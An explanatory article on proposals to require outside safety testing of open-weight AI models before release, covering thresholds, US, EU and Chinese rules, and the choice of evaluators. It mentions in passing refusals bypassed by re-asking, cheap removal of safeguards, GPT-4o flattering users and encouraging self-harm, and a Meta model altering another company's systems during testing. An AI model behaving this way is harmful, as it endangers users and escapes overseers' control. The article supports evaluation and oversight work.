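# Mandatory third-party evaluation before the release of open-weight AI models

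## What would it mean to require an outside test before a model's weights are published?

Mandatory third-party evaluation of open-weight AI models is a proposed legal requirement. Before publishing a model for anyone to download, a developer would have to let an outside body test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. No US law required this as of December 2026, though some developers voluntarily arrange outside tests.

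A model's weights are a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and "release" means publishing those weights. People often call such models open source, but the term usually overstates slightly what developers release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and training software.

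The alternative to publishing a model's weights is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of data, without giving them the weights.

Developers also build in safeguards, which are measures to make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. They train some of these into the weights, so that the model declines to write a computer virus, for example. Others are part of the hosted service, such as filters on inputs and outputs, staff who watch for abuse, and account bans. Publishing the weights releases only the trained-in safeguards, and people who have the weights can often remove them cheaply. A developer can publish its filters too, but anyone running the model on their own computer can leave them off.

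### Why release cannot be undone

In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the "toxicity testing" that the company required before release. 404 Media, in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models.

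On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer after a US export-control directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was back by July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

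A developer that hosts its model can also make smaller repairs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared.

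According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), removing a model from the big sharing sites puts a significant barrier in front of many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies and has no accounts to close. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

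Outside scrutiny after release, which worked for GPT-4o, comes too late for open weights because they cannot be recalled. This is the main argument for requiring the test before publication. Its premise is largely accepted, though people disagree about what follows from it. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, call release "one-directional". In July 2026, twenty-five companies, investors and foundations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. They too concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

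### What open weights are good for

Several of the signatories have a stake in the outcome because they publish open-weight models or sell the hardware that runs them. Much of their argument is still credible, because people without such a stake also make it.

Part of it is about competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without open weights a start-up or a university has to rent one from a handful of companies, at the price those companies set. The price difference can be large. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, compared costs in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. (Attackers get the same discount, of course.)

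Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can fine-tune a model for themselves.

Some research, including safety research, requires the weights themselves, because the researcher has to examine or change what happens inside the model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the US developer Thinking Machines explains its own release decision, points out that researchers know how shallow trained-in refusals are only because they could study open models directly. Open weights also let network defenders adapt a model to look for flaws in their own systems without sending details of those systems to anyone.

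Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the added risk if a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that releasing some models openly might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. Mandatory testing is meant to tell these models apart before release, but it also adds a cost for every model it covers, including the harmless ones.

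### Three kinds of assessment

"Testing a model" can mean quite different things, and a law would have to say which it wants.

A capability test measures what a model can do. In one exercise from UK AISI's comparison, for example, models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute gave each model ten runs and counted the steps it completed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released less than seven months earlier.

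The results of even a careful test like this can be disputed. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. But UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had just lost track of a long task.

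A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to do something harmful. The same study includes a small, incidental one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Such a result matters a great deal for a hosted model, because the safeguards stay in place as long as the company keeps them there, but it matters less for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues conclude that tests of open-weight models should measure what a well-resourced person could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.

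An audit examines the company. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the procedures that it promised or that the law prescribes. Illinois' SB 315, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes it, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with its rules. An audit of release procedures might well have caught the WizardLM 2 mistake, which was a skipped step. It would not have told anyone whether WizardLM 2 was dangerous, and a company with immaculate paperwork can still publish a dangerous model. (Some researchers use the word more widely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mean by it a combination of checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems, and they confine their proposal to models whose weights stay private.)

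### Who does the testing

Most developers test their own models, and they know them best, but they also want to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which the company racing to release a model also judges whether releasing it is too risky.

Hiring outsiders helps with this to some extent. Thinking Machines released the weights of its model Inkling on July 15, 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Before the release, it ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at how the model treats vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at signs that the model might scheme or sabotage. The company also did its own adversarial fine-tuning, training versions of the model to stop refusing requests and measuring how dangerous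 they were.

Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. That is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. The evaluation was thorough by the standards of the field, but Thinking Machines picked the testers and alone decided what their results meant for the release. Brundage and colleagues observe that such evaluations are usually done under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence their timing, their scope and whether anyone publishes the results.

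A mandated evaluator is a body, such as a government institute or a private laboratory, that the law requires or authorises to do the testing. The developer no longer chooses whether the test happens or what it covers. Brundage and colleagues report that voluntary testing by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has found problems before release that developers then fixed. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part in voluntary testing, which a mandate would prevent.

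### From trigger to recheck

Proposals for mandatory testing tend to blur two legal ideas. Under a duty to be tested, the developer must submit its model and wait for the result, but may then publish the model whatever the result. Under a licence to publish, the developer may not release the model until it has formal clearance. A licence needs much stronger justification because it gives someone the power to block a release, rather than just producing information.

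In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to gather evidence on open weights, including by setting criteria for which models should be tested before release. It did not recommend restricting open weights at that time. It treated licensing as a separate, stricter measure to hold in reserve in case the evidence of risk became significant.

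A developer that is refused a licence to publish a model's weights can still offer the model through hosted access. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for rules based on tiers like these, with the degree of openness tied to demonstrated safety.

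Whichever form it takes, a mandate has to settle eight things:

1. Trigger: which models the law covers, and what event starts the process.
2. Submission: what the developer must hand over or disclose, and how long before the planned release.
3. Access: whether the evaluator gets the weights or only a hosted version, and who guards the weights in the meantime.
4. Testing: which dangers the evaluator looks for, and whether it must alter the model as an attacker would.
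5. Finding: what counts as an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that the model exceeds the level of risk the rule sets. A rule based on marginal risk has a known weakness, which is that many small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.
6. Legal consequence: whether an adverse finding merely informs the developer, delays the release or forbids it.
7. Publication: how much of the result the public gets to see.
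8. Recheck: what happens when the model or the world changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the design, the tools a model can use or the way it is released.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of an invented model, Larch-2, which the law covers because it scores above the cut-off on a list of hacking tasks. The developer tells the regulator that it hopes to publish in eight weeks, and submits the weights for evaluation with its own test results and a digital fingerprint of the file. The evaluator's staff work in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment where they can run and alter the model but cannot copy it out. They test whether Larch-2 can attack a simulated company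 network, first as submitted and then after training it to stop refusing. The altered version completes the whole attack, which no downloadable model has yet done, and the evaluator issues an adverse finding. If the law requires only testing, the developer can still publish the next morning with that finding on the record. Under a law that requires a licence, the developer cannot publish, so it offers Larch-2 as a hosted service, spends two months retraining the model without much of its hacking material, submits it again and gets clearance. The regulator publishes a summary that omits the attack methods. A week before release, an engineer trains the model further to improve its use of software tools. The fingerprint no longer matches, and someone has to decide whether the clearance still applies.

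## Which open-weight models are tested before release today, and which would a mandate cover?

The law in the Larch-2 example covered the model because of its score on a list of hacking tasks. No US law works like that today. An American developer that publishes weights gets an outside test only if it arranges one, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. The EU asks for more, though mostly of models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. China's rules mainly cover chatbots and similar services available to the Chinese public.

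A mandate needs a way to choose which models to test. Most of the laws and bills so far start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This criterion would probably leave out some of the strongest open-weight models.

### What the US government reviews

The closest thing the US has to a pre-release test comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary,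 and nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing a model.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before public release. That suits a hosted model, which a company can open to a few customers first and to everyone later. A developer of open weights can follow the same sequence only by withholding the weights during the partner stage, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

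The order makes no exception for open weights, but the framework it told agencies to design does. Officials presented the framework to companies on August 4, two months after the order, and did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) added that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined, so even developers of hosted models could not be sure whether they were covered.

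From the start, the exclusion looked like it might not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the August 4 meeting had said that adding open models was under consideration. About a week later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). It is unclear whether the White House has made this change. No announcement of it seems to have followed by early December, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

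The voluntary system has become less voluntary for hosted models than the order suggests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes what happened to two companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two models. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center's term, de facto licensing, seems a fair description of these two cases, though nobody can yet tell how regular the practice is.

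The government has most closely examined models that a company can still switch off. The framework, as officials described it in August, leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### The Accord and the state laws

A separate agreement includes some developers of open-weight models. In late September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce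 a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The Accord extends to open-weight models, since Nvidia and OpenAI have signed it and both publish them, while the framework covers only hosted models. But the Accord's commitments do not tie the audit to any particular release, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire its auditor in December, publish a model's weights in February and get the auditor's report in the summer. Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers have not signed the Accord.

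Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but none requires an outside body to test a particular model before the developer releases it. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. The summary must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law allows developers to use none. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 goes furthest by requiring an annual compliance audit.

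### Europe: a duty with two exits

The EU's AI Act mainly uses a compute threshold to identify models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in that class (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

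The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, mainly the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. Developers qualify only if the licence is free and open, and many open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what. The exemption does not apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold. Developers who publish the weights of those models have the same duties as those who offer hosted access, including evaluating the model and attacking it as an adversary would.

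The Act does not specify who must evaluate models, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does for developers that sign it. Companies can use this voluntary document, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

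Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update to a well-studied model hardly needs a new outside team and a developer cannot hire evaluators who do not exist. But the developer initially decides which earlier model is comparable, and the second exception becomes easier to use as evaluators become scarcer. A company can also decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did in 2025. It must still evaluate its model under the Act, but it can propose another way to do so. The EU's requirement for outside testing therefore covers open-weight models, but only those above a compute threshold, and it applies mainly to developers that have volunteered for it.

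### China: filing for services, and perhaps export control

Since 2023, China's interim measures for generative AI services have required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessment deals largely with content, such as whether the system produces politically forbidden answers. The requirement applies to services offered to people in mainland China, so uploading weights to a sharing site does not seem to trigger it. A Chinese developer that offers such a service and also releases the weights will have gone through a review, but mostly for risks other than hacking or weapons.

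Draft export controls from October 2026 could matter more for the rest of the world. They led the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to ask whether access to open-weight models was coming to an end. An export control limits who abroad can get a technology. It would not be a safety test, because a government can impose one without measuring how dangerous the technology is.

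### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

The most developed US proposal for outside assessment is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers of developer, each carrying the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to. It must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when it deploys the model.
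- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counted with its affiliates over the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and undergo an independent compliance audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

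Everything depends on the first line, because a company below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer however rich it is. Outsiders can estimate where a model falls if its developer discloses two numbers. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given piece of text. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

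DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Z.AI's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because it is older and uses all its weights for every token.

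| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times the line | 38% of the line |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% | 7% |

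The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then train models further, for instance by rewarding them for solving problems, and they seldom disclose how much computing that takes. GLM-5 may therefore exceed the European threshold of 10^25, since later training would need only about half as much computing as the main run to push it over. The undisclosed computing matters little for the American threshold of 10^26, which GLM-5 would reach only if Z.AI had used nearly fourteen times as much computing for later training as for the main run.

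Its successor GLM-5.2 is the model that got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If GLM-5.2 took anything like the same computing to train, the FRONTIER Act would not apply to it, although it is just the sort of model that a test before release is supposed to catch. (Some newer open-weight models may well be above the line, but their developers would have to disclose the figures for anyone outside to know.)

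### Compute, capability or size

A compute threshold has advantages. Developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it, so they can plan for the test. The number is hard to dispute, and regulators can apply the rule without running the model. A threshold also exempts nearly all developers. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025, and no evaluator could examine more than a tiny fraction of them.

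Compute is a flawed measure because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of it. By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B took more than five times as much compute as GLM-5, which came out a year and a half later. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap between compute and ability because the smaller model gains abilities without the compute that went into producing them. Gomes also points out that removing a model's safeguards after release takes a negligible amount of compute, so a rule that counts operations will not capture it.

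According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise its thresholds by rule. That would make sense if training runs got bigger and the bill began to cover harmless models. For open-weight models, the more pressing need may be to lower the thresholds, and Congress would apparently have to amend the law to do that.

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do that is dangerous, so it would treat a cheap model and an expensive one alike if both could break into the same network. The executive order already uses such a threshold. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order's classified benchmark provides the structure a workable mandatory system would need, despite the order's disclaimer about licensing.

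A mandate that depends on test scores is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. The usual solution is to give many models a quick screening test and fully evaluate those that score high. If the developer runs the screening, a half-hearted attempt will produce a low score, and the model may never reach an outside evaluator. If the benchmark is classified, the developer has to ask the government to run it. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a company facing penalties would want to know the threshold in advance. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

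Thresholds based on developer size mainly protect universities and start-ups from the cost of a process built for companies with thousands of staff, which is a good reason to use them for annual audits and governance rules. They work less well for deciding which weights need testing, because once the weights are public, the danger does not depend on the publisher's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both size and compute, so an IVO would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that also train above 10^26 operations. Meta, which plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2, could qualify, but a small company with an equally capable open-weight model would not. Even in the top tier, the IVO would continuously assess the company's precautions rather than test each model before release.

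For a mandate aimed at open weights, a capability screen with a fairly low compute floor looks like the best combination. A floor of 10^24 operations, for example, would exempt the vast majority of models on the sharing sites but include both DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. The floor would only decide who had to run the screening, so the developer of a harmless model would bear a modest cost. It would still miss small models distilled or specialised for a dangerous task. The law could cover those by letting the regulator include individual models below the floor, as the European Commission can.

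### Should open models be included at all?

The July open letter against restricting open models, which Nvidia and others signed, now has more than 200 signatories, including every company in the six-member White House Accord except Anthropic. The signatories cite the benefits of open weights and argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They want lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions that would stifle competition or push development overseas. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

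Waiting for demonstrated harm works badly for open weights because nobody can recall them, though it is a reasonable rule for a product that its maker can withdraw. A test can show that a model is dangerous before anyone is hurt, and the letter does not rule out such testing. The signatories object to prohibition, and they even count rigorous evaluation among the things that openness makes possible.

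Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, starts from that distinction in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the industry's campaign "overshot its mark" by helping to get them exempted from review. His best example is Meta. During cybersecurity testing, its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside testing firm's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Under the August framework, the government could review a hosted successor, but Muse Spark 1.2 would be exempt because Meta plans to publish its weights. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it for that reason.

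It is hard to justify exempting open-weight models from testing on safety grounds. The usual argument is that testing them is pointless because users can remove their safeguards afterwards, but if the safeguards are easy to remove, the evaluator should test the model without them. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them through the company's own service or by distillation. That is true, but it is a weaker reply because a company can monitor its fine-tuning service and close it, and nobody can do that with weights on a stranger's computer.

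Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less, and the risk might hardly fall. The restrictions would also affect some countries more than others. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. For much of the world, downloading a finished model is the only realistic way to have one under local control.

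The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools they had banned. Both examples show people getting around restrictions, but neither involves a government holding back an open-weight model. The argument is also more against restriction than against testing, since Gomes lists pre-release evaluations and mandatory adversarial testing among the measures that could help.

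The two sides are closer on testing than the tone of the debate suggests, but they disagree sharply about what should follow a bad result. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail, and thinks reviews would be ineffective without it. The letter's signatories might well see such a ban as the premature restriction they fear, and Gomes would accept it only with some governed alternative, such as subsidised access through monitored cloud services. A testing requirement could probably win support from people who would oppose making developers get a licence to publish.

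Leaving open models out of the framework could also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, Fortune noted, because they avoid a month's delay. Many of those companies are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source developers a boost, "which is probably not what they want".

### Reaching developers abroad

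The voluntary framework was unlikely to cover Chinese models even without the exemption. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy explains in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that it depends on developers wanting to cooperate with the US government. A mandate could claim authority over foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any entity operating in foreign commerce, and the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, including by offering it for download, wherever they are based. But an American fine would be hard to enforce against a Beijing laboratory with no American staff or assets.

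The more practical route is to regulate companies that the government can reach. MacCarthy argues that people who want a large open model generally download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or use it on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can bind all of these companies. A rule could forbid them to distribute or serve a covered model until it had clearance. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered a milder order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed using its Entity List, which would cut off American access to the listed developers unless the user had a licence.

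The evaluator would not need the foreign developer's help, because it could download the published weights. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro after both were public. But this also means that testing would begin only after the weights were available. If a Chinese laboratory published a model on a Monday, an American evaluator could download it that day and spend six weeks testing it while Hugging Face and the cloud companies waited. Anyone determined to get the model could download it that same Monday from a server outside the United States.

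How useful the wait is depends on who the law is meant to stop. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and answers that driving a product underground puts it out of most people's reach. Both are partly right. A model's size also matters. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights in total, which take up about 744 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Anyone without a rack of specialised chips would have to rent them, which gives cloud companies some leverage. These companies can easily stop offering a model as a ready-made service, but they would find it much harder to detect a customer loading it onto a rented machine. Smaller models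 can run on a home computer, without a cloud company.

MacCarthy concedes that facilities and customers beyond US jurisdiction are the real gap, and proposes closing it by agreement with China. To give the United States something to bargain with, he would make compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market. That might influence developers who want American customers, since a six-week wait on the main platforms loses them business. It would have less influence on a developer that gives its weights away and does not depend on American revenue.

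If a mandate exempted foreign models, American developers would wait for clearance while Chinese competitors published freely on the same sites, giving users who wanted the newest open model another reason to choose a Chinese one. Requiring platforms to wait for clearance before hosting either country's models would remove that disadvantage inside the United States, but in other countries only American developers would still have to wait.

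## Should government institutes or accredited private labs do the testing?

Government institutes in Washington and London already test unreleased models, and a small industry of private evaluators does similar work under contract to developers. Neither is fully independent, because the institutes answer to politicians and the private evaluators get much of their work from the companies whose models they assess.

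### What the government institutes have done

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do without having to get past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, though NIST did not disclose whether any of the completed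 evaluations took place in one.

This experience is useful for a mandate, but none of the five companies releases mainly open-weight models. The five did not include Meta, Nvidia or Thinking Machines, which do publish weights.

Britain founded UK AISI after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The institute has published its own comparisons of open and hosted models, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. That assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete working attack from a software flaw it is given.

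UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget but no legal right to the models it tests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models before release. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

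The interruption was short, but it could happen again because UK AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and the developer may also have to satisfy its own government.

### How private evaluators compare

Private evaluators tend to specialise, as Inkling's testers did. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Other evaluators have separate commercial ties to developers. Scale AI, one of Inkling's testers, also sells training data to AI companies, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

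| | Government institute | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | Has it, or can get it from other agencies | Needs security clearances |
| Technical skill | Can borrow weapons experts from across government | Often excellent in one speciality, thin outside it |
| Speed | Small staff, slow public hiring | Can hire quickly if it has paying work |
| Independence from developers | Good on money, weaker if developers can withdraw access | Poor if the developer chooses and pays |
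| Independence from politicians | Poor for CAISI at present | Better, though a government could withdraw its licence |
| Acceptance abroad | Depends on how far other countries trust that government | Several countries could accredit the same lab |

Classified information matters most when testing for weapons risks. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester has to know where most people who try to make one fail, and governments keep much of that secret. Private labs can get clearances, as defence contractors do, but this takes time and the government can refuse. A lab needs much less secret knowledge to test whether a model can commit fraud or break into a network by well-known methods.

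The political problem is more serious than it looked a year ago. In April 2026 CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Kimi K3 assessment still came out six weeks later, but in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

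By November, the US centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 24 it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. It therefore seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models more than work on methods.

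None of this shows that anyone has altered a finding, and some people welcome the closer tie to the White House because it could bring the centre more prominence and money. But CAISI's findings are only advisory today. If an adverse finding could stop a large company from releasing its main product, the company would have a strong reason to ask the White House to intervene, and a centre with no permanent director would be badly placed to resist the resulting pressure.

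Congress has traditionally dealt with this by creating independent agencies, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss at will. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened that remedy. If so, moving the testers from CAISI to a new agency would help less than it once might have.

Other countries may also hesitate to rely on CAISI. It is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and NIST says one purpose of its agreements is a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition." CAISI's tests of Chinese models may be fair, but a Chinese developer or a European regulator could reasonably question whether the same body should promote American AI and judge its rivals. Joint work with UK AISI helps address this concern.

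### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

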